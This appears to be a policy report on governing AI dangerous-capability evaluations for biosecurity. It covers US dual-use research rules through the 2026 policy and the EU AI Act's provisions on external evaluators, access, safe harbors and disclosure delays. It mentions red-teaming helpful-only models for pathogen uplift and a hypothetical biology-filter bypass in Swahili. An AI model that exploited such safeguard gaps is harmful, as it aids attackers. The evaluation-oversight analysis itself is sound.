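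The board changed its view in March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the virus and that the findings could improve surveillance. There was also no private channel for sharing the redacted details with the people who needed them. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting was biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

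The failure is a warning for anyone who proposes to share AI test details only with "trusted networks". Microsoft's tiered access to its DNA-screening data shows that such a scheme can operate, but Microsoft built it before publication and found an organisation to run it. In 2012 officials tried to set one up while two journals waited to publish. The board also did not see the papers until both teams had made their viruses, so it could influence only what people read about the work.

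### Review before the experiment

On March 29, 2012, as the board met to reconsider, the US government issued its first DURC policy, which told federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions duties of their own. Together they worked as follows:

1. The scientist in charge checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, and whether it could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.
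2. If it met both conditions, a committee at the institution, called an institutional review entity, decided whether the work was DURC and weighed its risks and benefits.
3. The institution wrote a risk mitigation plan, which might require extra security, a safer experimental design or care over publication.
4. The federal funder reviewed the plan and could make it a condition of the grant.
5. The institution's committee reviewed the plan at least once a year.

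The list of agents made the first check easy, but an experiment on an unlisted virus could escape review no matter how dangerous it was. A policy issued in May 2024 was meant to fix this with two categories. Category 1 covered a longer list of agents. Category 2 covered experiments on any pathogen that might make it more capable of causing a pandemic. Category 2 experiments required a further review by the federal department that funded the work.

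The 2024 policy also addressed computational models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*) that the White House science office recommended oversight of models that could enable the design of novel biological agents or enhanced pandemic pathogens. An institution could ignore this recommendation without breaking the policy. The recommendation was also about models that design organisms, so it applies less clearly to a chatbot that explains laboratory technique.

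### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order directing the science office to revise or replace it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. After the order, NIH ended its support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended support for other projects of this kind until a new policy was in place, according to the University of Maine's summary of the NIH notice.

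The replacement came fourteen months later, on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It has no list of agents and covers research with any biological agent that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and produce one of seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy.

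The new policy also prohibits federal agencies from funding research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so. They may fund "potential" cases only after an independent third-party board has checked that the project doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. Risk plans, which under the older rules described how to do hazardous work safely, must now ensure that nobody does the prohibited work.

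The policy sets these deadlines, counted from July 20:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agencies set up a single third-party review board | October 18, 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | November 17, 2026, although another passage allows agencies until January 16, 2027 |
| Institutions set up their committees and name a contact person | January 16, 2027 |

NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The government-wide suspension ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's policy tracker, *Immediate*, still listed the projects as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. The government had therefore replaced the old system before the new one could process applications.

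Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research, including software that designs novel biological agents, "is not prohibited" unless it involves an entity of concern, such as an institution on a government list. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent resulting from such research. The science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body that will review the technology's use, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop anything. For AI, the policy is weaker than even the modest recommendation of 2024.

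One can reasonably argue that oversight should begin only when work reaches the laboratory. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out, someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. The government has also tightened control at the stage where designs become physical. Under a policy of November 5, 2026, recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) counter in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, an earlier version of the journal article, that once a dangerous design is public, it can serve as a blueprint for people in places where nobody screens DNA orders.

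### Who reviews an AI evaluation?

In biology, one university usually employs the scientist, runs the laboratory and receives the grant, so it is the obvious institution to review the research. An AI evaluation splits these roles between organisations. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model and SecureBio supplied the specialists. An uplift trial may also need a third organisation to provide a laboratory.

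The organisation that employs the testers should be the reviewing institution, because it controls who sees the answers and where they are stored. The developer should separately review the risk of giving that organisation its unrestricted model. If the developer did both reviews, it would gain another way to obstruct a critical evaluator.

Small evaluators will struggle to review themselves. The 2026 policy requires a committee of at least five people with enough biological expertise and no conflict of interest. SecureBio used three specialists in its conversations with GPT-5.5, and an independent researcher has no colleagues. A committee shared by several evaluators and run by a university or non-profit would solve this. It could draw reviewers from a larger pool and would see the same problems recur across tests.

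Ethics committees for human research can't simply take on this oversight. They protect the people who take part, and under US rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An uplift trial could therefore pass ethics review without anyone asking whether its results would help an attacker.

### What would trigger review?

An AI evaluation can involve nothing more than text or can end with live organisms in a laboratory. The 2026 policy treats these cases very differently:

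| Activity | Position under the 2026 policy | What a review designed for AI should check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a question set | Not prohibited, as computational work | Whether the questions or answer key reveal more than published sources do |
| Getting answers from a model | Not prohibited, even if the answer is a design for a new agent | Who will see the answers, how long anyone will keep them, and when testing must stop |
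| A laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in | Probably outside the ban, because serious consequences are unlikely | Whether the stand-in really is harmless, and what the results would teach an attacker |
| Making an agent that a model designed | Banned from federal funding if it meets the definition of dangerous research | Whether a safer experiment could answer the question |

The gap in the first two rows exists even though the policy's "significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard. The policy applies this only to research with a biological agent, which it defines as a physical organism or material, and a marked transcript of good virology advice is neither.

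The exception for entities of concern covers only research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. It does not seem to cover an American university that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and tests it in the United States, even if the model's developer is listed.

The policy's ban would be a poor model for AI evaluations because it covers research that "seeks" a dangerous outcome. Dangerous-capability evaluations always do this in a sense, so applying the ban literally to AI would forbid the tests meant to reveal the danger. The older policies fit better because they let reviewers approve hazardous work with conditions.

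Their trigger needs to change, though, so that an AI test requires review if it could produce information that gives an attacker meaningful uplift. The 2026 policy offers a sensible standard of likelihood. A project has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, and not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. By this standard, a test in which researchers ask a helpful-only model to improve a pathogen would clearly need biosecurity review, while a test of racial bias in medical advice would not.

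### Pandemic-scale risks first

Pannu and colleagues want developers and governments to test for dangerous capabilities, not for knowledge of particular pathogens. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of organisms to give others new traits, so a test built around a list of pathogens can miss a new combination. A model with no special knowledge of any listed virus might still predict well which changes would help viruses in general evade immunity. Pannu and colleagues consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms, but think they give false security when the danger is new.

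Because nobody can test for every possible misuse, Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could make it possible, faster or easier to create something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. This priority follows Category 2 of the 2024 policy. Toxins and germs that do not spread between people can kill many people, but such outbreaks are self-limiting. The earlier version of the article applies the same priority regardless of the user's intent, so it includes accidents.

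The article matches known categories of dual-use research to emerging abilities of AI models. When it was published, it described only one of its examples, the design of viral variants that can evade immunity, as fully realised and scientifically validated. Several others were under development. Evaluators can therefore use the list to decide what to test for, but it is not evidence that models can already do most of these things.

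The paper mainly concerns models that work on biological data such as genetic sequences. These models need different tests from chatbots. An evaluator can give a chatbot a bank of written questions, but has to give a genetic model a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, for example, adapted an existing benchmark for predicting the effects of changes in proteins. To find out whether a design works, someone may have to build it, which could cause an accident. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on something safer.

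The proposal also requires developers to set, before testing starts, a threshold for an unacceptable increase in capability and an action to take if the model crosses it. The action might be removing data from training, limiting access or sending the model to the government for a risk-benefit review. A review committee could refuse to approve a protocol that lacks either part. This would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a test as unimportant after seeing an alarming score.

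Some safeguards fail quickly once a model is public. The 2024 version describes an academic group that excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including humans, from a genetic model's training data. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the open model on data from such viruses. An evaluation of the original model alone would have missed the capabilities a user could add by retraining it, so a protocol for evaluating an open-weight model should include retraining.

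If the ranking guided review, tests of how to make a virus more transmissible or better at evading immunity would get the strictest checks. Tests about a non-contagious toxin would get a shorter review, and general questions about laboratory skills would normally get none.

This ranking's main weakness is that it puts severity ahead of likelihood. To use invented numbers, a toxin attack that killed 1,000 people and a pandemic that killed 10 million would cause equal expected harm if AI made the attack 10,000 times as likely as the pandemic. A gap that large is possible, since a toxin may be far easier to obtain than a new virus is to build. Pandemics are still the right place to start when testers have little time, but a developer that tests for nothing else could miss the most likely attack. Chemical weapons would need a separate ranking.

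### Does the template work?

The greatest advantage of dual-use research oversight is that review takes place before the work begins. A committee that reads an evaluation protocol can ask the evaluator to replace a dangerous question with a harmless one, or to let fewer people see the answers. Once the answers exist, the committee can only limit the damage. Biologists also know the procedure, so an evaluator that hires virologists would not have to explain what a risk plan is.

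A biology-style review could easily be too slow. The third-party board should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 for urgent cases, but outside evaluators usually have a new model for less than 30 days. The committee should therefore approve a protocol before the evaluator receives a model and let the evaluator reuse that protocol. The committee would need to review it again only if the questions, the safeguards or the expected level of capability changed substantially.

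The biology rules also depend heavily on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except for work with certain dangerous agents and toxins, which a separate programme regulates. The 2026 policy extends this coverage slightly. A university that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main funder, even if someone else pays for them. Companies without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent procedures, though refusing may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts.

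That last threat could matter to an AI company that sells to the government, but it currently gives the company no reason to review its evaluations, because the policy covers biological work, not computational work. According to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. An interagency group will consider rules for private funders.

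Replacing the list of agents with a general definition has made the rules harder to evade but harder to apply. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the 2026 policy defines the prohibited categories so broadly that it will weaken the country's response to infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would prefer investment in safe facilities and training. ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, but the concern is plausible. AI evaluators would face the same problem if a committee stopped every test that mentioned a pathogen. A short list of examples, published with the general definition, would help evaluators predict the committee's decisions without limiting review to the list.

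The scientist who wants to do a project and the institution that wants the grant are the first to decide whether it needs review. The 2026 policy adds several checks on them. Funders look for cases that the institution missed, false statements can lead to the loss of up to five years of funding, and the third-party board may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If the board audited the full 25%, an institution that made five false statements would have about a 76% chance of having at least one audited. If the board audited only 5%, the chance would be about 23%, and in either case the auditors would still have to notice that the statement was false.

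Evaluators have a similar incentive to call a test harmless, since they lose days of access during a review. Audits would help more than another layer of approval, because they would not interrupt most tests.

Nobody has shown that this kind of oversight reduces accidents or misuse. Serious events are rare, and a committee cannot observe any it may have prevented. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the 2026 policy as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies". Officials have an interest in criticising what they replaced, but five policies in fourteen years suggest that the government kept finding faults in them. The bird-flu board reversed itself after about three months. New facts partly explain the reversal, but the split vote shows that experts could disagree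 about the same manuscript.

Researchers could at least test whether committees are consistent by sending several of them the same ten evaluation protocols, two of which contain a serious security flaw planted by the researchers. If the committees found the flaws and mostly agreed on the other protocols, evaluators would have some reason to trust the committees' decisions. The test would be inexpensive and would quickly identify ineffective committees, but it would not prove that review prevents attacks.

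### Review without a federal grant

Private AI testing lacks a public funder that can insist on review, but an outside evaluator still needs something from someone else. It needs the unrestricted model. A developer can make review a condition of access, much as Anthropic now asks test sites to meet security conditions before they run cyber evaluations. Most of the procedure could then carry over:

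| Biology rule | Version for outside AI evaluations | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Review before funding | Approval of the protocol before the evaluator receives the model | The developer, through the access agreement |
| Risk mitigation plan | Rules on staff, storage, deletion and publication | The evaluator's committee, with outside inspections |
| Halt the work and report unexpected danger within 24 hours | Stop if the answers are more hazardous than the committee expected, and tell the committee and developer | The evaluator |
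| Yearly review | Renewal every year, and whenever a much more capable model arrives | The committee |
| Random audits of negative statements | Checks on a sample of tests that nobody sent for review | A body independent of both companies |
| Loss of federal money | Loss of access to unrestricted models | The developer, with an appeal to someone else |

The appeal in the last row is necessary because a developer, unlike NIH, is the subject of the research and could call a critical report a breach of the risk plan. The access agreement should therefore let the developer suspend access immediately for a security failure, but leave the final decision to the independent body.

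This leverage does not exist for someone who tests a public chatbot with an ordinary account. Mandatory committee review would be impractical for such testers and pointless for most of their tests. Voluntary review could still help a researcher who plans to ask about weapons, because a committee's approval would be good evidence of the researcher's intentions if the developer later suspended the account. If a non-profit ran the committee, people without a university affiliation could use it too.

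A company needs nobody's permission to test its own model. Companies could set up review committees voluntarily, but they would choose the members and could overrule the committees. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a law could also require developers to have hazardous test protocols reviewed by people they do not employ. Congress had not enacted a broad federal AI law by mid-November.

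## External evaluators under the EU AI Act

Outsiders can get access to an AI model in two ways under the European Union's AI Act. A developer can admit them under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also order a developer to give access to the Commission's AI Office and to experts the Commission appoints. Neither route gives the public a right of access, and under the Code the developer chooses which applicants to admit.

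The Act hardly mentions outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes a passage from the Act's preamble about testing powerful models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Code's first draft, in November 2024, went further and called for independent expert testing before deployment. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, described mandatory outside assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. The final Code, published on July 10, 2025, kept the requirement, with two exemptions.

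The requirement is in the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The chapter covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

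### Evaluation before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, in addition to the developers' own testing. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every developer has to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

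A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would raise it.

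The exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a developer could also use it repeatedly. The Code lets a model become a reference without outside testing, once the developer has completed its own full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and reported to the AI Office. If five successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the fifth would score about 10% higher than the last model that outsiders tested, even though each increase looked unimportant. Developers have to justify each use of the exemption to the AI Office, which could object.

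The other exemption is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An exemption like this is necessary because few people can evaluate nuclear risks. But a developer could also fail to find anyone because it offered poor terms, so the AI Office should look at what the developer offered as well as how long it searched.

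Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect any trade secrets they will see. Background checks apply to contractors who could access an unreleased model's weights, and the Code keeps this rule for external evaluators.

External evaluators must also be independent. The Code defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches conclusions free from its control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. Because the definition includes individuals, a self-employed researcher could qualify, whereas OpenAI's trusted-access programmes for biology accept only organisations.

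### What evaluators receive

Appendix 3.4 sets out what a developer must give the people who run these evaluations, whether they are employees or outsiders. It includes:

- **Access:** as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought. Evaluators may also need the raw scores for each possible next word, the values inside the model as it works, and measurements of how small changes to the model would affect its output.
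- **Information:** the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time:** enough to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Support:** enough computing power, staff and engineering help, including help with refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

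The deepest access on this list resembles AL3, the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but the words "as appropriate" give the developer wide discretion to offer less. The time benchmark is also flexible. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, less than a third of the benchmark, but a developer could argue that repeating an existing test takes less time than designing a new one.

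The Code's criteria for evaluators' qualifications are also flexible, but here the flexibility helps outsiders. A doctorate, three years of relevant work, or the creation of a widely used test can each indicate expertise. A developer that followed the Code's wording could not reasonably reject a skilled evaluator just for lacking an academic post.

Developers report the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. In it, they must explain why they chose an evaluator, or why they used none, and include any available external reports. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore notice if a developer always chooses the same friendly evaluator, but outsiders may not be able to.

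### How much financial dependence is too much?

The Code's definition of independence does not settle whether an evaluator can accept a fee. A single payment is different from relying on a company financially, but the Code gives no figure at which payment becomes dependence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they test. They also mention subtler ties, such as shares a former employee still owns or the hope of a job at the company.

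The AI Office is trying to make the definition more precise. It invited experts to a workshop on July 15, 2026, and 19 organisations took part. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office wants to score evaluators on qualifications and independence and publish at least parts of the scoring system. The workshop report appeared on October 21, more than a year after the Code, and presents the office's current views, not final rules.

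A stricter standard already exists. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude organisations that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It would also prohibit payment that depends on the findings. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside companies, but its conditions would suit external evaluations just as well. They are also easier to check than "dependence", because a contract shows whether payment depends on the result.

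Scores could lead to a list of approved evaluators. *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* (Bertuzzi, March 2025) reported that the Commission's network might help create a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers. A list would help small developers find evaluators. But if the AI Office gave great weight to previous work on unreleased models, the list would favour organisations that developers had already chosen.

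### Access after release

Measure 3.5 covers models already on the market. Developers must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version they sell, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide access through the internet, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting people download the model. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too.

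Developers choose the evaluators but must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security rules can differ between versions of a model. A developer could therefore admit many people to test the public version's safeguards and only a few specialists to test a helpful-only version. This fits the risks better than one set of rules for every outside test.

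In return for access, evaluators get protection similar to the legal and technical safe harbors that American researchers have proposed. A developer may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" over their testing or publications, as long as they meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use people's sensitive data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows.
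3. They do not knowingly do anything with the model that creates a significant risk to the public's safety or security.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The public safety condition is the most difficult one to apply to biology. An evaluator might ask a helpful-only model how to make a virus spread more easily, to test whether it can give a correct answer. If a developer could treat asking the question as a significant risk, it could withdraw protection from the evaluators who most need it. That reading would defeat the purpose of giving them a helpful-only model, and signatories to the Code are meant to interpret its terms in light of that kind of purpose. The condition should instead deny protection to someone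 who tries out the answer on a dangerous virus or passes it to people who might. Developers could remove the doubt by listing permitted tests in the access agreement.

The protection also applies only to evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so it does not cover a person who tests a chatbot's biology safeguards from an ordinary account. It does not clearly prevent a developer from refusing a critic's next application, which may be a more effective punishment than a lawsuit. Even with free access, small groups would still need funding for salaries.

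### The 30-business-day limit

A developer's disclosure procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. For example, if an evaluator tells a developer on Monday, January 11, 2027, that its chatbot's biology filter fails in Swahili, the thirtieth business day is Monday, February 22, counting from the next day and excluding only weekends. The evaluator can publish on February 23 even if the developer has not repaired the filter.

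The Code's glossary does not define a business day. An American developer might not count the federal holidays on January 18 and February 15, which would move the last day of the delay to February 24. In either case, the evaluator could publish well before April 11, when the 90-day period common in software security would end. The shorter limit puts more pressure on the developer but leaves less time for a difficult repair.

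The limit does not apply if a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides whether this exception applies. Presumably the developer will decide first, because the limit is part of its own disclosure procedure. The developer has an obvious interest in applying the exception, and the Code sets no maximum for the longer delay.

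In the Swahili example, the developer might announce on February 19 that it needs until June. An evaluator who disagreed could publish on February 23, but might lose the protection against retaliation if the exception turned out to apply. The evaluator could instead wait, but the developer might ask for more time in June. The AI Office can examine whether a developer is complying with the Act, and it has opened a complaint tool, but the Code provides no way for an evaluator with a finished report to get a quick ruling.

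A good ruling would withhold only the hazardous parts of the report. The evaluator could still publish that the filter failed in one language, how often, and when the developer learned of the problem. Naming the language would help attackers somewhat, so the evaluator might leave it out until the filter is fixed.

The AI Office would be the most suitable judge, with help from a biologist who does not work for the developer. It could rule within ten business days and set a date for reconsidering any delay. The office knows that the question is open. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, the November 27 announcement of a workshop on embedded evaluation, asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay publication, and for how long.

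The Code sets no comparable limit for evaluators who test a model before release. Their reports go into the Model Report only as far as confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators are supposed to keep control over publication. But a contract could keep a finding private for much longer than 30 business days, so an evaluator who wants to publish should negotiate a deadline before the tests begin.

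### Evaluations by the Commission

The other route applies whether or not a developer has signed the Code. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.

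The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. An evaluation can proceed as follows:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf.
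3. It adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs, the technical conditions and the deadline.
4. The developer provides the access without technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.
5. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it.

The access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. It can also include everything the developer's employees can reach, and the regulation does not cap it there. This is potentially much deeper than any access OpenAI's or Anthropic's embedded evaluators have received. But the Commission must request access appropriate to the evaluation, so it could not demand the weights just to repeat a multiple-choice test.

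The Commission can also require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the developer from training its next model on the test questions or learning what the Commission suspects. However, logs help detect theft and accidents, such as the attacks on real companies that Anthropic found in its transcripts. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own records in place of the developer's, but the Commission should do so for any test involving weapons advice, and give an independent security team access to them.

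#### Choosing the experts

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, a standing list or its normal procurement procedures, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The rules for the panel, published on EUR-Lex, call for experts who are independent of every AI provider, not just the one under investigation.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers during at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the Commission might have to exclude many of the people who know most about testing unreleased models. For example, SecureBio tested OpenAI models in April and June 2026, so the Commission would have to consider any contract behind that work before appointing SecureBio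 to an evaluation in January 2027.

Experts must declare their interests, maintain suitable security and keep sensitive information confidential. A developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have no duty to accept an unwelcome evaluator under their voluntary programmes.

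The three kinds of access differ most in the following ways:

| Question | Before release, under the Code | After release, under the Code | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators? | The developer | The developer, using published criteria | The Commission |
| What can the developer do with the test questions and answers? | Not store or analyse them without permission | Use them only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and train on them only with permission | Nothing, if the Commission has logging disabled |
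| When can the evaluators publish? | The contract decides | After 30 business days at most, unless the exception applies | The regulation gives them no right to publish |

Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission could not simply publish a report, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a public second opinion. If they found that the model gave dangerous advice, they could tell the Commission, which could act on it. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing its own summary with the hazardous details removed.

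The Commission has powers that no voluntary evaluator has. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the EU market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the maximum fine for obstructing an evaluation is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

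### The rules in practice

Most leading Western developers have accepted the Code's safety chapter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act but can do so by other means, so an evaluator cannot rely on the Code's commitments when testing their models.

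A developer can sign the code of practice without giving researchers access. Any selection criteria that developers may have published under Measure 3.5 are hard to find. Without them, independent researchers do not know whom to contact, what security is necessary or how long a decision will take. Developers could meet this duty to publish with little effort, and the AI Office should start by checking whether they have.

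The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the Commission relied on developers' goodwill. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not produced an agreement. UK AISI, which has no legal power to demand access, had already tested Mythos.

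The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, a Saturday. Mätzler, who has represented AI developers, gives the more plausible date of Monday, August 24, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 describes the replies from more than 30 companies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq separates the two sets more clearly. The requests do not show that anyone broke the law.

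These requests suggest that the AI Office is checking whether developers use external evaluators. They are not evaluations under Article 92, which Mondaq describes only as a possible next step. By early December, the Commission had not announced any such evaluation, but the regulation does not require an announcement, so it may have started one privately.

On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But the Commission needs people who can evaluate models to make this threat credible. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged it to expand its AI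 safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruits technical specialists. They pointed to UK AISI, which pays unusually well for a government body and approaches candidates directly.

### Too narrow for researchers

Some researchers want the rules to guarantee deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine more than a model's outputs to uncover latent risks, and that the security problems of doing this remotely have technical solutions. The final Code partly meets their demand by mentioning internal data and helpful-only models. But it lets the developer judge what is appropriate, and an evaluator may not know which internal data would be useful until they have seen some of it.

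The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. The Code is open to this criticism because it lists discrimination among the subjects that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks, but not among the four risks that every developer must assess. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If old and new chatbots are equally biased in their medical advice, a developer can argue that the bias is not a systemic risk.

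This matters less for tests that need no special access, such as the one of ChatGPT Health, than for research that needs the developer's training data to find out why a model treats patients differently. Neither the Code nor Article 92 gives researchers a right to that data. Measure 3.5 also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because it limits access to models on the market and their less-protected versions.

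### Too intrusive for providers

Industry objected to the Code's demands even before the final version. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission on a draft of the Code, appears in the German parliament's lobby register. It calls for flexible methods, such as letting outsiders contribute to a company's internal tests or take part in bug bounties, instead of an emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. It also objects to fixing evaluators' qualifications before there is good evidence about which ones matter.

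The point about qualifications was reasonable, and the AI Office's continuing work on its scoring system suggests that caution was justified. The final Code addresses the point by treating degrees and experience as indications of competence, not strict requirements. The proposed alternatives to deep access are less convincing. A bug bounty can show that a safeguard fails, but it is a poor way to measure what a model could do without safeguards. An outsider who contributes to an internal test depends on the company to run and report it honestly.

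Developers have a stronger case on security. Every person with access to a model's weights is another possible source of a leak. Under Article 92, a developer might have to give access to an expert it did not choose, with its usual logging turned off. According to The Decoder, a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to a model, and Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. The July regulation requires the Commission to assess its experts' security, but it does not specify how the Commission will secure its own systems.

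The Commission could address much of this by keeping the weights on the developer's premises and letting experts work there, supervised by its own security staff. It should also start with the least access needed to answer its question, and ask for the weights only when tests of a helpful-only model leave a specific doubt. That would protect the developer's secrets without giving the developer control over who runs the tests or what they find.
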